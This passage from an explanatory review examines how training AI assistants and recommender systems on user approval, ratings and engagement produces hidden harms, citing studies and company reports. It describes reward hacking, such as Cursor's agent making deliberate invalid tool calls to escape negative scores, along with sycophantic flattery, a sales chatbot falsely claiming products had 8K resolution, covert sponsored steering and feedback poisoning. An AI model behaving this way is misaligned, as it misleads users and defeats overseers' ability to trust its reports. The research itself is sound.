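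They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model, with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
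| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. With a million prompts for each version, that is about 1,000 hearts versus 1,280, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

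Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The paper reports losses of 4% and 16%, but the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so these percentages don't measure how much usefulness was lost. Safety violations rose slightly in both versions.

The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data, and training rewarded goodbyes even when the user had more to say. In one sample, a model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

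These goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that researchers noticed when they read the replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Relationship conversations on Claude also had unusually high potential for disempowerment, so Meta's gains came partly in an area where pleasing users can be risky. The paper doesn't report a measure of sycophancy, so it isn't clear whether the cheerful versions also agreed with more bad ideas.

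### Live training at Cursor

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of programmers using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can collect reactions, update the model, test it and release it in about five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

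This is a company's report on its own product, and it gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 10% of replies had originally drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, for instance, a relative drop of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users even if its work was no better.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid calls, so the agent could escape a negative score. Cursor Tab can similarly get a zero by showing nothing, but Cursor designed its formula that way so that the model would hold back weak suggestions. With Composer, discarding invalid calls rewarded the agent for dodging hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

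The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't.

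This is plausible for code that visibly fails, but the two examples support it only weakly. Both loopholes developed while real users were supplying the reactions. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring, not complaints, caught the unnecessary questions, and a user could easily mistake such a question for diligence. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. When users can't see what the model did, a reward based on their reactions can't do that.

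### Users who can't see the result

*Learning through Discernment* compared tasks whose results users could see with tasks whose results they couldn't. Small models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. A separate model judged approval from the users' reactions alone.

In an online shop, the simulated customers knew whether the agent had bought the right product, but one version of the judge mistook polite messages like "thank you so much for trying" for approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, with the agents almost never completing a purchase. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs with this judge stayed close to the performance of agents trained on the true results. Those four then declined over the next six weeks for unknown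 reasons.

In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The strict judge correctly recognized their thanks, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks dropped from 25% to 2%. The same model trained on the true results improved from 28% to 35%.

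There were only 20 airline tasks and three runs of each kind. Training on true results also lowered the model's overall score, from 23% to 13%, so some of the damage came from the training method. Most of these failures were lapses of skill, not deception, but the customers' sincere thanks did not reveal them.

### Learning from replies and engagement

Some newer methods learn from what users write instead of whether they approve. A model often improves its answer after reading the user's next message, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses those improvements to train the model to answer better the first time. Training on WildChat conversations improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. But Williams and colleagues found that standard tests can miss harm learned from feedback.

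*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports gains from users' written feedback, but its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations. It leaves continual training on a live model's conversations to future work. In the simulations, by contrast, harmful behavior grew over repeated rounds, as each new version of the model produced the conversations used to train the next. A single round of training on old conversations gives a model less opportunity to learn what its users will reward.

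Other developers judge their models by how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models whose developers A/B test every update for "breadth", or how many users engage, and "depth", or how much those users engage. Depth is averaged only over people who use the product, so it can rise just because light users have left. The developers also report breadth, which would reveal that loss, but neither metric measures whether the extra use did anyone good.

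A model can also improve its ratings by changing what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that users learn what a model is good at and adjust their requests. Suppose an assistant satisfies users on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If users ask equal numbers of each, the satisfaction rate is 70%. If they give up on some hard questions, so that only 20% of all questions are hard, the rate rises to 82%, although the answers haven't improved. In an A/B test, a version that discouraged hard questions would therefore look better. But the same adjustment can be harmless, because a better model's advantage may appear only after people discover what it can do.

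Approval can also reward deception when a model writes for an audience other than its user. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| What the model competed for | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6% |

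This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The models misled third parties, so this isn't quite misbehavior toward a user, and a dishonest seller might welcome it. But the incentive is the same as in the therapy and booking conversations, because the audience rewards what it finds convincing but can't easily check.

Some users may also deliberately give false feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users, who could only prompt a model and rate its answers, was enough to make it adopt false claims and repeat them to everyone. Because few people rate answers, a small organized group could make up a noticeable share of the ratings on an obscure subject.

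### Ratings given after the outcome

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. When a simulated shopper rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction but reduced the shopper's actual benefit to below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the models had it when none did.

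In the alternative method, another model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw this outcome before giving a rating. Trained on these ratings, the chatbot learned to admit that no television met the requirement. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. As long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence them, exaggeration no longer earns a better rating.

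Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Benefit could range from −1, for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, for buying the cheapest one that did.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
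|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even though the other one left people worse off on average.

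The experiment's conditions favored delayed ratings. Participants weren't spending their own money, they had one clear requirement, and they learned the outcome within the same session. Outside an experiment, outcomes may take months to appear and have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of events.

Developers could use real outcomes where they have them. A travel company could ask for a rating after the departure date, when a false booking would be obvious. *Learning through Discernment* suggests learning from later actions, such as a returned product or a canceled booking, which don't depend on how polite the user is. Neither approach would catch an assistant that talked someone out of a trip, since there would be no booking to cancel or rate.

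## Experiments on what people notice and what they prefer

Most experiments on training models for approval have used simulated users, who may be easier or harder to fool than real people. In other experiments, researchers controlled the behavior of an assistant that real people used. They knew whether it was flattering someone, promoting a product or giving a wrong answer, so they could compare what it did with what people noticed and how people rated it.

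### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the US, on what happens when an AI model takes someone's side in a quarrel. Two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, first appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to either approve or disapprove of their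 actions. The approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Effect of approval, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
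| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approving replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends, and people rated those replies higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

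People did not seem to recognize the approving model as biased. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of model as objective equally often. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user admitted to pretending for two years that they were unemployed to their girlfriend, a model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

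The live chats are closer to ordinary use, but they make the harm harder to establish. Nobody knew who had been at fault in those conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Forum users had given verdicts on the imagined disputes, though those verdicts reflect the users' own norms.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the approving model got higher ratings because people enjoyed its support or because they resented the disapproving model's criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because, in practice, people often read neutral replies as approving.

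### Liking praise or disliking criticism

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. To create it, they had a model answer normally and then removed any validating language in a second step.

In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the flattering or the neutral assistant. Those who used the flattering one felt that it offered more understanding and did more for their self-esteem, but the two groups did not measurably differ in how they judged the practical advice. People therefore seem to like praise itself, not only the absence of criticism.

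In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report a result that complicates the findings of Cheng and colleagues. Among 1,099 participants who had a single conversation about a conflict, those who talked to the flattering assistant blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The two groups measured different things, so both results can be right. But some of the gap in willingness to apologize may have arisen because a critical model persuaded people to make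 amends, while the flattering model changed little.

Both of these assistants used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain gave the model one of three sets of instructions, or none, and had 200 people discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. They separately tested how often each version still gave correct answers after a user had repeatedly argued for wrong ones.

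| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | Respect, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

People rated their satisfaction and how respectful they found the assistant, each on a five-point scale. They gave the objective version the lowest ratings, although it was instructed to be respectful and helpful. They gave the other three versions similar ratings, even though the strongly flattering one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would treat a move toward frankness as a decline in quality and might not notice a move from the default to strong flattery.

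This doesn't establish that participants preferred false answers, because they discussed matters of opinion and did not see the accuracy test. The objective version may have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed differences of about a quarter of a point.

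In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version they used, so flattery did no measurable harm. The emails were easy to write, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, so people may not have needed much help.

### Advertising inside an answer

An advertisement in a chatbot's answer can look like ordinary advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its replies. They assigned 179 people to a version with no advertising, unlabeled advertising, or advertising disclosed by a notice.

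Even with the notice, 49% of participants detected no ads. Many saw product names but didn't think of them as advertising. People rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When they learned about the ads, they described them as manipulative and intrusive. Their earlier good ratings therefore depended on not knowing about the ads.

Very few people clicked on the notice. Several instead asked the chatbot about its advertising or tried to change their privacy settings by typing a request.

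In slides hosted by the FTC, Holtz noted that the experiment's sample was fairly small, which makes findings of no difference less convincing. He also asked whether sponsored search results would have produced the same reactions.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a larger experiment with newer models, in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with the assistant.

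Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, people choosing without promotion should have ended up with one about 20% of the time. Promotion in the search engine therefore added about 2 percentage points, while promotion by the assistant added about 41. The sponsored books were presumably no worse than the others on average, but many people chose a book they would not have chosen without the promotion.

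Most participants didn't detect the steering. When the researchers instructed the model to hide its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. Marking books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence, though the researchers could have missed a small reduction.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) eliminated the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, although this remedy did not apply to the promotion of harmful products. The instruction helps only users who suspect advertising and think to use it, and most people in the book experiment did not know they needed it.

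### Slanted suggestions

Writing assistants can influence people without recommending anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favor one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and a later survey showed that it had also shifted the writers' own attitudes.

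That experiment used GPT-3-era technology, but the concern applies even when nobody deliberately builds in a political slant. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions, points out that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest. It argues that writers take up suggestions the same way whether the bias is obvious or hidden.

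The effect may also be too small to see in one piece of writing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI system gave more generic or exoticized descriptions of Indian festivals and foods. An author could find every suggestion reasonable and accept it, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many texts.

### Approving wrong answers

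With factual questions, researchers can check whether the answers people approve are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's approval, using question-answering and programming tasks. Evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the models had this training.

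The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when it gave the correct answer or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval was therefore an unreliable measure of correctness, since people accepted well-argued wrong answers and doubted poorly argued correct ones.

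In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students, all beginners in machine learning, two faulty programs to fix. Each student used two chatbots built on GPT-4.1, one that agreed with their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

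Their ratings hardly reflected this. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they gave the correcting chatbot higher scores for offering alternative ideas and for how much they thought they had improved, so the ratings gave some useful information, but only when the questions were specific.

Afterward, the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Seven (29%) mentioned something related to excessive agreement. Five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. Several students who had seen a difference blamed their own questions for it. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked for any.

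The correcting chatbot correctly told another student that a model was overfitting, meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely and would do poorly on new data. The student didn't believe this, ignored the suggested fix, and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability as a result. A developer reading that score would have counted a correct answer as a failure.

These shares probably overestimate how often people would notice the same conduct in ordinary use, because researchers ask participants to think about what the assistant did. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the students had also just used two versions one after the other. Someone using an assistant at home usually sees only one answer and has no researcher asking about it.

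### When people notice and object

People can recognize strong flattery when asked about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tested a questionnaire on chatbots with high and low sycophancy. Raters scored the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a high-sycophancy chatbot would exceed one of a low-sycophancy chatbot about 95% of the time.

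People penalized some forms of sycophancy but not others. Fawning was associated with lower trust (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and excitement with higher trust (correlations of about 0.25), while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. A developer responding to ratings could therefore reasonably tone down the fawning, which is the easiest part of sycophancy to recognize, and leave the uncritical agreement untouched.

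Some students in Bo and colleagues' experiment treated a chatbot's tone as a warning. One said that a chatbot's agreement made them take its answers "with a grain of salt". When the interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday life, half the students described overly agreeable ones that gave inconsistent answers. Most of the 24 had still missed the agreeable chatbot in the experiment, so knowing about the problem didn't guarantee that they would spot it.

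Users also object without being asked, as the backlash against the April 2025 version of GPT-4o showed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of flattery by ChatGPT. About 9% of them expressed serious concerns, such as that constant validation could encourage people to cut off relationships, and about 1% described a loss of trust. Others defended the behavior, and some compared it to accepted methods in psychotherapy. These figures reflect only what people chose to write about, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT users noticed flattery.

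In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, half the participants learned that an AI had written the reply, while the other half believed that a person had. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they knew it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. A label can therefore lower an assistant's ratings without protecting its users. A warning that the assistant tends to take the user's side might work better than this label, which disclosed only that the adviser was an AI.

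There is too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about expertise. Bo and colleagues found that neither familiarity with machine learning nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who noticed the agreement, but all the participants were novices, and a sample of 24 could easily miss a real effect. Frequent chatbot users' understanding of the task was harmed less. One student said wrong information was easy to identify in a field they knew well, which is plausible but helps little when someone asks about an unfamiliar subject.

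People don't seem to tire of flattery just from hearing it for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with an assistant in 12 sessions, as part of an experiment with 1,364 participants. Those with the flattering assistant felt more understood than the others at the start, and the gap grew. The assistant's flattery was probably less crude than that of the GPT-4o version that users mocked, so people may still tire of cruder praise.

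Waiting before asking people for a rating helps more when they learn new facts in the meantime. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers rated the misleading sales chatbot lower once they knew how their purchase had turned out. People who ask about a friendship or a career may never get such a clear result.

### Services whose quality stays unknown

Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. A shopper can judge the color of a shirt before buying it and the taste of canned soup after eating it. But a patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix may recover just as well as one whose appendix was diseased, so the patient can't tell from the recovery whether the operation was necessary.

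Car repairs have the same problem. If the car runs afterward, the driver doesn't know whether the mechanic replaced a broken part or a working one. Darby and Karni argued that some fraud survives even when sellers compete, because customers have to pay to check a diagnosis, for instance by getting a second one. Anderson's fraud surveys fit this account, since people who paid for something that never arrived were about three times as likely to complain as victims of sham computer repairs.

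An assistant's answers also vary in how easily users can judge them. A user can judge a slogan by reading it and a recipe by cooking it. But someone who asks for a summary of a contract may never learn that the summary left out a dangerous clause, because the clause may never apply. Similarly, someone who asks for advice about a quarrel and decides not to apologize doesn't find out how the apology would have gone.

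The same answer can be a credence good for one user and easy to check for another. A programmer with good tests can see whether a repair works, while a beginner may have to trust the assistant. Users who can see a result may still not know its cause. Students in Bo and colleagues' study could see their programs' scores, but some blamed a poor result on their own lack of skill.

### Six kinds of harm that leave no complaint

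Credence goods explain only some of the harms missing from complaints. In the experiments, people also failed to object because they liked what the assistant did, because the assistant hid something, or because the harm fell on someone else. The table groups these harms by why the user stays silent and gives one experimental result for each, with the method that revealed it.

| Kind of harm | Example | Why the user doesn't complain | How researchers found it |
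|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomed | An adviser approves of conduct that a forum had judged wrong | The approval feels like good advice | They compared the advice with the forum's verdict |
| Hidden | An assistant steers a reader toward a sponsored book | The recommendation looks impartial | They had chosen the sponsored books themselves |
| Delayed | After three weeks with a flattering assistant, people are less satisfied with their social lives | The effect comes long after the pleasant conversation | They surveyed people repeatedly and compared them with users of a neutral assistant |
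| Beyond the user's ability to check | A beginner follows irrelevant programming advice for several turns | The beginner doesn't know enough to reject it | They had planted the faults and knew the solutions |
| Spread thinly | Shoppers spend more without getting better products | Each person loses only a little | They compared shopping with and without a chatbot |
| Borne by third parties | Someone doesn't receive an apology | The person harmed never used the assistant | They read the messages participants wrote to the other person |

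The delayed example comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found a small effect. People with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. Such a harm would be hard to report, because nobody could tell from their own life that their satisfaction would otherwise have been 0.19 points higher.

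The example of thinly spread harm comes from the economics publication ProMarket, which describes an experiment on shopping with conversational AI. If an assistant caused people to overpay by $3 on each of 10 million purchases, they would lose $30 million in total. Yet hardly anyone would write to a company about $3, even if they noticed it.

These harms go uncounted for different reasons. In the earlier formula, hidden, delayed and uncheckable harms have a low noticing rate. So do welcomed harms, because the user sees what the assistant did but doesn't regard it as wrong. The user may even give a thumbs-up, as in the flagged Claude conversations that users rated highly. A thinly spread harm can also have a low reporting rate, because complaining takes more effort than the loss is worth. The formula doesn't cover harm to third parties, since it counts only what users notice and report. Such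 harm is misbehavior in the sense used here only if it also goes against the user's interests or instructions.

One piece of advice can belong to several of the six categories. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a friend deserves no apology. The user welcomes the advice, the friend is hurt, and the user may lose the friendship months later without connecting the loss to the conversation. Adding the counts for each category would count this case three times.

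The categories also need different safeguards. A clearer label might expose a hidden advertisement, but it wouldn't help with praise that the user already recognizes and enjoys. An expert reviewer could catch bad programming advice. To detect a small increase in spending, a company would have to compare the purchases of many customers, including some who shopped without the assistant, because a reviewer couldn't detect it by reading one conversation.

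## What recommender systems learned about likes and satisfaction

Social media and video companies were learning from quick user reactions long before AI assistants existed. Their recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, rely heavily on clicks and likes. Some of these companies have compared large groups of users for months or years, long enough to find out whether people who click more are also more satisfied and more likely to return.

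### How a feed is ranked

For each available post, the system predicts how likely a user is to click, like or comment, and how long they will watch. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

score = a × chance of a click + b × chance of a like + c × chance of a comment + d × expected watch time

In *Ranking by engagement* (2023), Tom Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, explains that the best predictors are often the rates at which this user has engaged with similar posts and other users have engaged with this one. The company chooses the weights, and changing them can reverse the order of two posts even if nobody behaves differently. In this made-up example, only likes and emoji reactions count.

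| | Friend's vacation photo | Political rant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 1% (love) | 5% (angry) |
| Score if a reaction counts as one like | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Score if a reaction counts as five likes | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) combined public evidence with the experience of people from seven large platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Clicks and likes therefore help a company find content that keeps people using its product, although the ordinary feeds in such comparisons also included measures of quality.

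### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

In 2011, YouTube optimized for clicks and views, according to an employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. This may have encouraged sensational titles and thumbnails that attracted viewers but left them dissatisfied. In 2012, YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first, but retention rose over the long term.

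People can also watch a video to the end and regret it. YouTube therefore asks some viewers what they thought of a video, and has trained a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would respond. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the two goals of its recommendation system.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that survey respondents rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, much like the chatbot users who gave a perfect 5 and then criticized the chatbot in an interview. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

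Surveys can correct for clicks that people regret, but they don't show whether a satisfied viewer has been misled. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. The company also tries to predict whether content is authoritative.

### Facebook's comments and reactions

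In 2018, Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interaction", which favored posts likely to draw comments and reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) cites internal documents showing that from 2017 the company's formula counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook's theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. Before the change, an employee asked on an internal message board whether it would lead to more controversial posts. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that posts likely to draw these reactions were also likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait.

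The fivefold weight applied to love, laughter, surprise and sadness as well as anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accuses the Washington Post's coverage of playing this down. Reason (2021) adds that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, or about 26 to 1, so the weight must have helped many posts that people loved. But the system scored each post separately, so love reactions on other posts did not reduce the boost a post got from making people angry.

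About four years after introducing the reactions, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* says Facebook did this because users disliked seeing angry reactions. In the example above, the rant's score would drop to 0.06, and the photo's would be 0.22. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the Post's report, says the cut had no effect on engagement. So Facebook seems to have gained little from rewarding anger, although angry reactions were so rare that an effect would have been hard to detect.

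The larger change of 2018 barely raised users' reported satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which it increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

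### Did Twitter users want what they were shown?

The Facebook figures come mostly from leaked documents, so outsiders can't fully check them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

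The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility toward the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | – | −0.17 |
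| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Yet participants wanted the tweets in that feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter would have misjudged what these users wanted from political content if it had relied on a high engagement rate.

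Milli and colleagues also picked the ten tweets that each person had said they most wanted to see. This selection contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Choosing tweets by what people say they want can therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided.

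The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on opinions.

A newer study suggests that some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts X's algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15).

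Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them at all, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but at 27 times the weight of a like, they would account for about two-thirds of the total weight if every other action counted the same as a like. An angry reply could therefore lead the algorithm to show the user more posts like the one they objected to.

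This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers could analyze only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Replies may still be useful to the company, since participants in the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues said that effortful actions such as long comments tend to be especially valuable for retention. An action can therefore predict that someone will return without showing that they liked what they saw.

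### How people can use a product more and get less from it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain this gap with a mathematical model. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who only watches what the guest eats can't tell which.

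In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. At some point, system 2 gets nothing more from the content, but every further item still takes up time.

Suppose each item takes 1 unit of time and is worth 1.5 units to system 2 until system 2 is satisfied. If p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, the user sees an average of p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted items before leaving, which is four if p is 80% and nine if p is 90%.

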